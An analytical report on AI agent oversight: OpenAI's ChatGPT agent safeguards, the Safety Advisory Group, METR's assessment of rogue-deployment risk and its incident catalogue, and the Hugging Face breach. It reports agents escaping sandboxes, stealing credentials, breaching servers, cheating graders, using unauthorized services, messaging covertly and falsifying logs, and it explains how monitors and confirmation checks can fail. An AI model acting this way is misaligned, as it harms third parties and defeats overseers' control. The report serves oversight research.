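That is a good reason to keep the attacks secret, but publishing a detection rate would not help an attacker much. OpenAI published such rates for the two monitors that screen for help with biological weapons. On deliberately hard examples, the more thorough monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous content, and about a third of its alarms were false. Dana would have learned a lot from the same two figures for prompt injection.

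Three other safeguards had no published test results either. When the agent used its visual browser on a sensitive site, such as an email or bank account, "Watch Mode" paused it if the user became inactive or left the conversation. This made it likely that the user was present, but not that they were following what the agent did. The terminal could only send requests to download images or certain datasets. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory so that planted text could not make the agent reveal information from earlier conversations.

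The limits on the terminal and memory are easier to trust because they don't depend on the model recognizing an attack. But they don't restrict the browser or the connected accounts, which the stranger would use to reach Dana's files. OpenAI also said it might revisit all three measures after launch, so anyone relying on the review later would need to check which were still in place.

### Asking the user first

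OpenAI trained the agent to ask for confirmation before actions with outside effects, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests it asked in 91.0% of the cases where it should have, close to the rates for the two Operators. OpenAI considers this an underestimate because many of the recorded failures were errors in the test. The rate was higher for the most serious actions, at 100.0% for financial transactions and for changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages.

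Testers also manually ran eight tasks in which the agent might share sensitive data by mistake, and it passed all eight. The true failure rate could still be as high as 31%, since an agent that failed that often would pass all eight about one time in twenty.

OpenAI reported the confirmation rates as evidence about mistakes, but it also listed confirmation as a defence against prompt injection, which is a different problem. The system card says the model was trained to ask for confirmation, and mentions no software that forces it to ask. Text that causes the agent to send a file might also lead it to conclude that the user has already agreed. The card also doesn't report how often the agent asked unnecessarily, which affects how carefully people read the requests.

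A rough calculation shows how much the protection from confirmation requests depends on the user. Suppose planted text fools the agent with probability r, the agent asks before the harmful step with probability a, and the user approves with probability c, which OpenAI did not measure. Leaving out the monitors, the attack succeeds with probability r(1 − a + ac). OpenAI's least favourable figures give r = 0.33 and a = 0.91. The attack then succeeds 3% of the time if the user refuses every harmful request (c = 0), 18% if the user approves half of them, and 30% if the user approves nine in ten, which is barely below the 33% expected without confirmation. The values of r and a come from separate tests, and a fooled agent may ask less often, so these results do not predict real attack rates.

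There are good reasons to think c is high for many users. MiniScope's simulation of Gmail use showed that a permission system can interrupt people often. Nearly all such requests are harmless. If Dana approved 20 a day and one in 2,000 came from an attacker, she would see a malicious request about every 100 working days, after correctly clicking "yes" roughly 2,000 times. Zhu and Cai warn about users who get into the habit of approving requests, and the Frontier Model Forum, to which OpenAI belongs, has also acknowledged the problem. The simulation supports this concern, but it counted requests rather than careless approvals, so it doesn't show how high c is.

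An appendix to OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on catastrophic risks, describes the kind of evidence that would settle the matter. It discusses people who review warnings from an automated monitor, and suggests showing that this works through empirical studies in which users with relevant expertise reliably understood the warnings and acted before significant harm occurred. The appendix is only illustrative and concerns far more dangerous models, but a similar study of ordinary users would have been more useful than a more precise measure of how often the agent asks.

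OpenAI's newer agents rely less on a user watching the screen. In September 2026, OpenAI launched "dots", agents that run continuously on their own cloud computers and use the apps a person connects. Watch Mode would make little sense for dots, which are meant to work while the user is away. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) instead describes custom rules that the user sets and a separate check before a dot acts. A check outside the agent is better than relying on the agent to check itself, because text that fools one may not fool the other. It helps less if it is a similar model reading the same text, because the two may well fail together.

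The training against harmful requests from users had mixed results. The agent refused 97.0% of disallowed financial tasks, such as gambling. It refused 89.0% of high-stakes ones, such as transfers between accounts, while the o3 version of Operator refused 98%.

### The Safety Advisory Group

The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a committee of leaders from different parts of OpenAI, reviews the launches that fall under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, appoints the members and the chair. Members serve renewable one-year terms. The framework does not name the members.

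The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) receives two main reports. The Capabilities Report gives the results of tests of what the model can do. The Safeguards Report lists the ways the deployment could lead to severe harm, the safeguards against each, the evidence that they work, the remaining risk, and any notable gaps in the information. The SAG can ask for deeper research, including outside evaluations and independent expert opinions. It then recommends deployment, asks for more evidence about the safeguards, or finds them insufficient and proposes changes.

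To recommend deployment, the group must be confident that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The framework does not define this phrase numerically. It tells staff to choose a measure and a threshold for each safeguard, but the final judgement depends on all the evidence and on the risk that other companies' models already pose. Careful reviewers could therefore read the same reports and disagree about whether a product meets the standard.

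The standard also covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. The framework tracks three areas of capability that might cause such harm: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. Stealing a firm's files with one email would fall far below the threshold. The system card reports only one SAG finding about safeguards, which is that those against biological and chemical harm were sufficient. OpenAI had applied them as a precaution, without definite evidence that the agent could help a novice cause such harm.

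The evidence behind that finding was far more detailed than anything published on prompt injection. Sixteen testers with relevant doctorates tried to get dangerous information out of the agent, and 16 of their 179 submissions exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. In each case, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that the content was acceptable. The research group FAR.AI spent 40 hours on its own tests and found three partial weaknesses. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent while it reasoned and used tools, which could become a single point of failure. It also found the agent more resistant than comparable models it had tested.

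The SAG only advises leadership, which makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. Leadership can also decide without the SAG, which cannot "filibuster" under the framework. Above leadership, the board's Safety and Security Committee can demand information and review decisions, and the board can reverse them. OpenAI (2025) told governments before that year's Paris AI summit that the committee could delay a major release until its safety concerns were resolved.

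### The framework since 2025

OpenAI revised the rules that applied to ChatGPT agent in April 2025, three months before its launch. OpenAI had said under the earlier rules that it would not release any model that presented more than a "medium" risk, according to Fortune (2025). The new version dropped that label and allowed the release of highly capable models with sufficient safeguards. It also allowed OpenAI to lower its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI publicly disclosed the change, stayed more protective than the competitor and did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Experts disagreed about whether the new version was an improvement.

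In May 2026, OpenAI added a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices meet new laws in California and the European Union. OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The framework has two thresholds, High and Critical. If a model reached Critical, OpenAI was to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not yet worked out what those would be. By August, OpenAI had found signs that Astra, a model still in development, might be Critical in cybersecurity. The company announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused one kind of training for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold and would revise the framework.

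OpenAI also disclosed that its monitoring had not covered all the training and testing in which models used tools. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the gap included the model that had broken into another company's systems in July, because OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do. The new monitoring checks a model's internal activity at every token and passes suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators. If staff cannot rule out a serious breach within 30 minutes of an alert, they are expected to stop the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

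On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* designated the model Critical and described stronger safeguards for its release, while still linking to the April 2025 framework. OpenAI therefore seems to have set out the requirements for its most dangerous class of model in a post about the first such model, rather than in a standard fixed beforehand. The requirements aren't necessarily weak, but a reviewer who knows which product is waiting for release may find it harder to set a demanding test.

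The people who prepare the evidence may have changed too. The Financial Times reported that, at the end of July, OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI denied this and said that research leaders for each area now report to its head of safety, according to an update in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026). In both accounts, senior staff in existing teams are responsible for the separate areas. The accounts differ on whether a single team still exists, which matters for risks such as agent hijacking that don't fall within one area.

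### What the government testers found

The most serious security flaw on record in ChatGPT agent was found after OpenAI's own review. Early access to the product helped CAISI's staff understand how its parts fitted together, and they later attacked the released version. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two new vulnerabilities in the product's ordinary software. Under certain circumstances, these could have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach during a session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

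CAISI at first thought the product's other protections made both flaws useless to an attacker. It then found it could bypass those protections by combining the flaws with an agent hijacking attack. The combined attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report, but in its post it does not give the date of the discovery or say whether anyone else had exploited the flaws.

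No test in the system card's section on injection could have revealed this attack, because part of it lay outside the model. Someone examining only the model would have missed the two software flaws, and even a software reviewer would have dismissed them, as CAISI nearly did, without also examining the model. This is good evidence for Zhu and Cai's view that reviewers should test the whole configured system, and it shows the value of a team with expertise in both software and models.

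The UK AI Security Institute tested ChatGPT agent's safeguards against biological misuse. Starting in May 2025, two months before the launch, it looked for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that defeat the safeguards across many requests. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes, internal policies, the monitors' written reasoning, and versions of the model without some guardrails. The teams met about once a week, and OpenAI fixed each weakness before the next round of testing.

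According to the system card, the institute found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent, all of which OpenAI patched. By September, the institute had made more than a dozen detailed reports, which also covered GPT-5. Some of the problems were in the product's configuration and let harmful content in or out without triggering moderation. OpenAI adds that late in the work, a successful attack needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while the testers were developing it. A real attacker would probably have been banned before finishing, but OpenAI had turned off bans for the institute's tests.

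Nearly all of this information comes from OpenAI, the company under test. The AI Security Institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that OpenAI gave it in-depth access, and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) confirms that CAISI's work led to security improvements. Both refer readers to the companies' posts for the findings. Even the UK institute's opinion that the safeguards had become substantially stronger is public only through OpenAI. The company had little reason to invent an attack that embarrassed it, so what it reported is probably accurate, but outsiders can't check whether the testers found anything that OpenAI left out.

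### Insiders as judges

One objection to the SAG is that its members judge their own employer's launch. Leadership appoints them and can decline to reappoint anyone who objects too often. If leadership overrules them, the public may never learn of it. In the framework, OpenAI promises to publish the reasoning behind major deployment decisions, but it offers a summary of the SAG's recommendation only to employees who ask.

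Defenders of internal review can answer that nobody outside the company sees enough information early enough. The SAG's report on biological safeguards contained details that OpenAI could not safely publish. An internal group can ask for another test the week before a launch, while CAISI found its attack on a product that people were already using. Internal caution can also delay a release. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI delayed another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before launching dots.

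This answer justifies having an internal group, but not relying on one. The UK institute saw the monitors' reasoning and worked on the safeguards for two months before release, which shows that outsiders can learn a great deal in time if a company gives them access. Insiders can also miss problems. The 2026 monitoring gap was inside OpenAI's own systems, and its staff had misjudged their own model. The published record doesn't show that the SAG judged the safeguards against prompt injection, the risk that most concerns Dana.

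OpenAI has since moved closer to its critics' position. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* called for stronger public institutions to test models before deployment. In November, the company announced that four outside organizations, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would assess its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, resolving disputes and publication. These assessors could see much of what the SAG sees, and their jobs would not depend on OpenAI's leadership. Under the April 2025 framework, however, the chief executive would still decide whether to launch, and only the board could reverse that decision.

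## METR's assessment of agents inside four AI companies

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced agents. In November, OpenAI chose it as one of four organizations to assess OpenAI's models from inside the company. Earlier that year, METR had examined the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use for their own work. It published the results in May in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

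METR wanted to know whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission. This would be an extreme kind of unintended action. When Dana's assistant deletes her newsletters, it is at least working on a job she gave it, and she can switch it off, whereas nobody at the company would know that a rogue deployment was running.

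### From private access to a public report

Each company first gave METR access to the most capable model or models it was using internally, including their raw chains of thought, which are their unedited written reasoning. A summary might omit the steps an assessor most needs to see.

The companies also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was improving. METR collected much of this through a questionnaire. Cotra (2026), one of the METR researchers who ran the process, describes it in *Total research transparency would be nice*. Every question needed an obvious connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so METR could ask whether a model's design let it reason in something other than ordinary language (all four companies said no), but could not ask for a detailed description of how a company trained its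 models. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers before METR received them.

Vetted answers are probably more careful than casual ones, and a false statement in one would be a real risk for the company. But the questionnaire could only test concerns METR already had. Cotra writes that it left no room to discover "unknown unknowns".

METR next wrote a private report for each company, and each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose. Until then, only a small group at METR could see all the evidence. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) explains that it restricts information about unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who use codenames. This protects the companies' secrets, but it also meant that few people could challenge the team's reasoning during the work. Cotra recalls that new considerations came up once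 the team could talk to a wider range of colleagues.

The last step was the public report. It covers February 16 to March 16, so its information was already two months old when the report came out.

METR assessed each company as a whole, whereas most outside evaluations examine one model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives two good reasons for this wider approach. Some of the most severe risks may arise while a model is used only inside the company, often long before its release, and many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo will also assess OpenAI from the inside, so it has a stake in the argument. Still, CAISI's attack on ChatGPT agent, which needed flaws in both the software and the model, supports the second reason.

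### Means, motive and opportunity

METR organized its evidence under three headings borrowed from criminal investigation. Means covers the harmful actions agents could take, motive covers whether the agents might attempt them, and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed despite the company's safeguards.

METR judged the agents' means, or capabilities, using benchmarks, open-ended challenges (in one, agents tried to hack METR's own systems) and the companies' accounts of the work their agents did. METR's *Progress Report March - June 2026* gives the example of MirrorCode, a benchmark METR built with the research group Epoch, in which the agent has to recreate a complex program in a different programming language without seeing the source code. Agents completed some tasks of this kind that would take a person weeks. They were strongest on tasks where progress is easy to check, and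 significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and predicting what an adversary would do. A rogue deployment would need all three of these skills to stay hidden for long.

The evidence on motive came largely from how agents behaved on difficult tasks. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) quotes METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts at one programming task once the task was hard enough. Companies report much lower rates in their own documents, which 80,000 Hours attributes to differences in task difficulty. METR also considered which behaviours the companies' training rewards, the companies' own red-teaming, and experiments on models that researchers had deliberately made to misbehave. It gave little weight to artificial demonstrations of misalignment or to benchmarks that measure a model's tendency to misbehave.

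80,000 Hours uses computing power to explain how an agent that cheats on tests might also come to run secretly on a company's computers. Agents usually have a limited amount of computing power, and training rewards them for appearing to finish the job, so an agent might take more just to complete its task. That is a plausible motive for a small, short-lived secret deployment, but much weaker evidence that an agent would try to keep one going after the task was over. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

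To assess opportunity, METR studied the companies' monitoring. One of its researchers spent several weeks testing Anthropic's monitoring from inside the company, in a separate project that an Anthropic employee had initiated. METR found that monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although the systems varied in quality.

Much of the assessment depended on whether the people or programs monitoring an agent could learn its plans from its written reasoning. According to METR, each company's most capable model could not, because of its design, carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Such training may cause the reasoning to stop reflecting what the model is actually doing. From this evidence and its own tests of how well models performed without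 written reasoning and how misleading that reasoning could be, METR concluded that monitoring it was likely to work. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) has since reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which makes such reasoning less dependable for oversight.

METR concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a deployment of significant scale from an active investigation, or kept one running against a high-priority effort to shut it down. METR did not report that any agent had started a rogue deployment.

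METR gave no probability for "plausibly" and no numerical threshold for "highly robust", so its conclusion leaves much to judgement, as OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" standard does. METR's conclusion is somewhat easier to dispute, however, because it specifies the kind of effort that would defeat a rogue deployment.

The reassuring half of the conclusion rests almost entirely on agents lacking the skill to carry out a robust rogue deployment. Such a deployment requires means, motive and opportunity, so if agents lack the means, it matters less whether METR judged their motives correctly. But developers are working hard to improve this kind of skill, and METR expected the plausible robustness of rogue deployments to increase substantially within months. Once agents can plan and hide competently, reassurance will have to come from evidence about motive or opportunity, which is harder to check,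 partly because it relies on what companies say about their training and monitoring.

### The incident catalogue

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases so far in which agents took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR collected them for the risk report and adds new ones as it finds them.

| Where the incidents came from | Number |
|---|---|
| METR's tests of the models that companies shared | 18 |
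| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the pilot, anonymously | 2 |

METR scores each incident on two scales. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its intended scope, and deception is what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions. Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it subverts routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists an active human investigation or an attempt to shut it down. A language model, Claude Opus 4.7, then places the incident within its tier. It scores overreach by how hard a person would have found it to achieve the same thing, and deception by how hard the behaviour would have been to discover reliably.

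A mild case described by 80,000 Hours can illustrate the method, though the scores suggested here are not METR's. Claude Opus 4.6 was supposed to use GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, through an account it had the password for, but the account had run out of credit. In its reasoning, the agent acknowledged that the instructions called for GPT-3.5 but noted that the scoring program checked only the output. It then found a free model online and used that instead.

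The case would qualify for the catalogue because the agent's reasoning shows that it was departing from its instructions. The agent went outside its task by using a service nobody had offered it, but it didn't break through any security, so the incident belongs in a low tier for overreach. It would also rank low within that tier, since anyone with a web browser could have done the same. On deception, the agent relied on a gap in the checking, but 80,000 Hours doesn't report that it lied or hid anything, and a person reading the log would have noticed the switch at once. If the agent had told the user that GPT-3.5 produced the output, its deception score would have been higher and its overreach score unchanged.

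Of the 44 incidents, 25 involved both overreach and deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent took effective steps to disable monitoring or erase evidence from its transcripts or other logs, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident if the company had applied it.

It is harder for an agent to erase evidence from the logs than to leave a tidy result. 80,000 Hours recounts a case from Anthropic in which an agent gave up on a difficult cryptographic puzzle, tricked the program that checked its answer, and arranged for its workaround to delete itself afterwards. That might have misled someone who inspected only the finished files, but Anthropic could still see the agent run the clean-up commands.

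These figures describe the catalogue and can't be used to estimate how often agents misbehave. METR judged more than 100 solutions in its own tests to be cheating and picked the 18 most interesting after a quick review. The public cases depend on what companies choose to publish. Nearly half of the catalogue comes from Anthropic's system cards and none of it from public documents by Google or Meta, which probably reflects differences in the companies' reporting more than in their agents. Some of the public accounts are so short that METR found them hard to interpret and grade.

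The least informative result is that no case involved effective erasure. Even in a random sample of 44, finding none would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true share as high as 6.6%. But the sample is not random, and an agent that successfully erased its traces would be the least likely to appear in it. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or report.

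A smaller concern is that the grader, Claude Opus 4.7, might be lenient toward behaviour like its own. Seven of the incidents come from its own system card, and another 14 come from the cards of two other Claude models. The tiers limit how much any leniency could affect the results, and METR has published its rubric, prompts and individual scores, so others can repeat the grading with a different model or with people.

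### What the companies could withhold

METR says it receives no money from AI companies and does not accept donations from employees of the leading ones. But companies give it free use of their models, and it could not study their internal agents without their cooperation. METR also says that it depends on good working relationships with them and that this affected the pilot, which was "not designed to provide robust accountability".

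The assessment's most serious weakness was that any company could leave, for any reason, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information, and METR would not announce the departure. Readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and left when it saw its private report. The option to leave may also have influenced the findings on the four named companies, since METR knew that it could lose a participant by pressing too hard.

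Companies could also redact or anonymize any non-public information about themselves. METR promised to note a redaction only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it calls subjective. Some interesting supporting details were removed without notice. METR says, though readers cannot verify it, that nothing important to its conclusions was missing except where it noted otherwise.

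Other compromises were less formal. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions, and in some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the main assessment. Leaving out a claim that one can't defend is ordinary good practice, but a wish to be tactful can more easily influence judgments about relevance. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. Readers therefore learn that the quality of monitoring varied but not which companies did it poorly, so the company with the worst monitoring feels little public pressure to improve it.

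A reader commenting on METR's summary concluded that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. This seems right as long as participation is voluntary. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, a newsletter article about the report, points out that no US federal framework requires companies to undergo such an assessment. METR's finding also could not stop a company from using an agent. Its influence came from publication and from how the companies chose to use their private reports.

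The pilot was still more independent than earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit certain reports for the company's review and approval. In the pilot, the companies could control their own information but could not veto the report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. It also saw unreleased models, their raw reasoning and details of internal monitoring at four competing firms. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group sees more of OpenAI than METR did, but it could not publish a finding if OpenAI's leadership objected.

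These terms did not immediately become standard. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 before its September release under an unpaid agreement that let Anthropic review and edit the summary, although METR signed off on the final text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) disclose in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes in response to its comments. They began the review before Anthropic announced broader access for independent evaluators, and they expected different terms in future.

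METR wrote its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) under a different agreement, which let it disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to keep other developers from seeing confidential information. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

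| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot, May | Redact or anonymize its own non-public information, or leave silently | Redactions METR considered highly relevant |
| Evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, September | Review and edit the summary | That Anthropic had this right |
| Review of Anthropic's risk report, October | Veto or redact the review | No redactions, minor changes |
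| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, November | Redact non-public information | Most of the key evidence redacted |

Readers of the November assessment could see less of the evidence but knew much better what was missing, though knowing this does not let them check the conclusion. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that outside assessors should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that other scientists can assess the assessors. If evaluators release only a verdict, a company can choose a friendly evaluator and few people will notice. Cotra accepts that some redaction is unavoidable because companies have legitimate secrets. But the argument applies to METR as much as to anyone, since readers of the pilot had to trust METR's judgement about which omissions mattered.

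### The planned repeat

METR designed the exercise to run periodically and tentatively planned another round for late 2026. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second risk assessment exercise, dated August to October 2026. As of early December, no second report on all four companies appears to have come out. METR's later publications each focused on one developer, including an investigation at OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident.

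A second round would be especially useful because METR expected its first conclusion to go out of date quickly. METR judged the best agents available in March too clumsy to sustain a rogue deployment, and the companies have released several generations of models since.

METR has proposed a new set of questions for developers. These would cover a company's internal incidents and whether training may be suppressing signs of worse misalignment, whether internal agents could cause serious harm without being caught, and how much AI is speeding up the company's own progress. The question about training addresses a gap in the incident catalogue. If a company trains its agents on the misbehaviour it detects, recorded incidents may fall because the agents behave better or because they have become better at avoiding detection.

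## The outside investigation of the Hugging Face incident

In May 2026, METR found that routine monitoring could have caught every incident in its catalogue if the company had applied it. Two months later, agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while the monitors most likely to catch them were not running. OpenAI investigated the incident itself and let three outside researchers examine the agents' behaviour.

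### What happened in July 2026

OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measure how well an agent can exploit weaknesses in software. In each task, the agent must use a specific weakness in a target program to obtain a secret piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, in sandboxes without internet access.

In its technical report, OpenAI says agents reached the internet on July 8 and began exchanging messages the same day. On July 10, an agent found Hugging Face users' credentials exposed online and shared them with the others. Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face production servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the company's infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites Hugging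 Face's count of roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on July 16. OpenAI contacted it the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe. On July 19, a security tool at OpenAI raised an alert about attacks on the company's research systems. On July 20, OpenAI realized that its own agents were probably responsible for the break-in, and it said so publicly the next day. The agents had continued attacking the research systems after losing access to Hugging Face. If they had not attacked those systems, OpenAI might have had to learn of their involvement from Hugging Face, whose investigators had found an OpenAI address in their records.

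Two models took part. One, a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release, did most of the damage. The other, GPT-5.6 Sol, is publicly available but was running with reduced safeguards. Nobody had told either model to attack Hugging Face.

### Why the safeguards did not stop the agents

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the evaluation ran without the protections on the company's public products. Those include classifiers that block dangerous hacking requests, standing instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds, and a second model that reviews risky actions. OpenAI left out the classifiers on purpose because it wanted to measure the most its models could do, and classifiers would have stopped them from attempting the tasks. That reason does not apply to the standing instructions, because a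 model told to stay in its sandbox could still have attacked its assigned target.

OpenAI monitored its models' written reasoning in many of its training runs and most of its internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. The sandboxes had no direct internet access, but they could reach shared internal systems that did, and the agents exploited previously unknown flaws to reach the internet through those systems.

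Staff had several chances to notice the problem earlier. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an unauthorized message board and agents reaching the internet when they should not have. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages. On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On July 5, after heavy agent traffic had knocked out an internal service, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to it. They closed the known gaps and later rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the agents' messages. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7.

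According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or its significance, although the June 27 responders had already found it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed and failed to act on several signs. OpenAI's technical report says early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its summary, published the same day, says they should have.

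OpenAI partly blames the test for the agents' behaviour. Before the incident, none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. OpenAI had also let some agents reason far more than its products allow, and the longer agents worked, the more likely they were to join the message board.

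Training had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents increasingly probed systems outside their tasks and shared information without permission. Training sometimes rewarded this behaviour. In one case, an agent meant to recreate a software library found a way to reach the hidden original, copied it and received a high score.

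### Safeguards tested after the event

OpenAI then tested how the safeguards that were missing during the incident might have performed. In a new evaluation based on ExploitGym, running models with the software and standing instructions of a public product reduced their tendency to compromise infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI also says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

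The first result suggests that ordinary instructions can make a large difference, which is useful because they take very little effort to add. But OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary and says that the tendency "can" fall this far, which may describe the best case. It gives a ratio without the underlying rates. It also doesn't say which model it tested, and it had locked away the one that did most of the damage. In one place in its report, OpenAI credits the improvement to ChatGPT's setup, and in another to the setup of Codex, its coding agent.

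Reducing risky behaviour a hundredfold would not necessarily reduce the harm a hundredfold. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If the reduction had applied evenly to them, about seven would still have joined, and it took only one to find and share the credentials. Seven agents would probably have achieved much less than 700, but they might still have broken in.

Hindsight is a bigger problem for the claim about monitors. OpenAI acknowledges that it used lessons from the incident to improve its monitors' ability to recognize this kind of behaviour, and it then tested them on the same incident. The result shows that the monitors could catch a repeat, but not how well they would detect something new. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate, and false alarms are a particular difficulty here because every agent in a hacking test has legitimate reasons to discuss hacking.

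An alert would also have helped only if someone had acted on it. A tool raised the alarm on June 27, but the evaluation continued. Even a prompt response might have come too late for others. On July 9, agents took over a workspace that a customer was renting from Modal, a cloud company, and an alert one day before the breach would have come after that takeover.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR published its 91-page account of the outside investigation, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, on August 26, 2026, the same day as OpenAI's report. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR worked with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI did not pay them, but it let them use its models for free to analyse the data. METR values this free use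 at roughly $400,000.

OpenAI engaged CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. It lists CrowdStrike among the experts "retained to assist counsel", a phrase that usually describes a paid adviser to a company's lawyers, although OpenAI does not mention a fee. OpenAI's report does not set out CrowdStrike's conclusions separately, so readers can't tell which findings CrowdStrike confirmed.

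The three researchers agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, any concealment, any collaboration, and whether ExploitGym had contributed. OpenAI had asked for the last question, which was reasonable but could lead to an answer that put some of the blame on a test other people designed. Nearly all the evidence came from July 7 to 13.

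The agreement excluded the questions that bore most directly on OpenAI's own conduct. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists several excluded topics, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security compromise, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and remedies. The attacks on OpenAI's systems after July 13 were also out of scope. The report therefore neither confirms nor disputes OpenAI's account of its missed warnings.

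### Checking the evidence

OpenAI first planned a single visit of about two days and supplied around 80 transcripts, the full records of individual agents' reasoning and actions. The researchers asked for more and received about 200. They then tried to trace a random sample of the agents' messages to the agents that wrote them. The results suggested that most of the relevant activity was missing from the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample, estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the researchers back to review a much fuller set.

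The final collection held about 1,300 transcripts. The researchers could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to an agent in it. Some transcripts have gaps, so METR estimates that they cover a bit over 90% of the message traffic. The larger set also changed the findings. The researchers discovered only on their last visit that agents had succeeded in falsifying some records of their own actions, which a report written after the planned two days would have missed.

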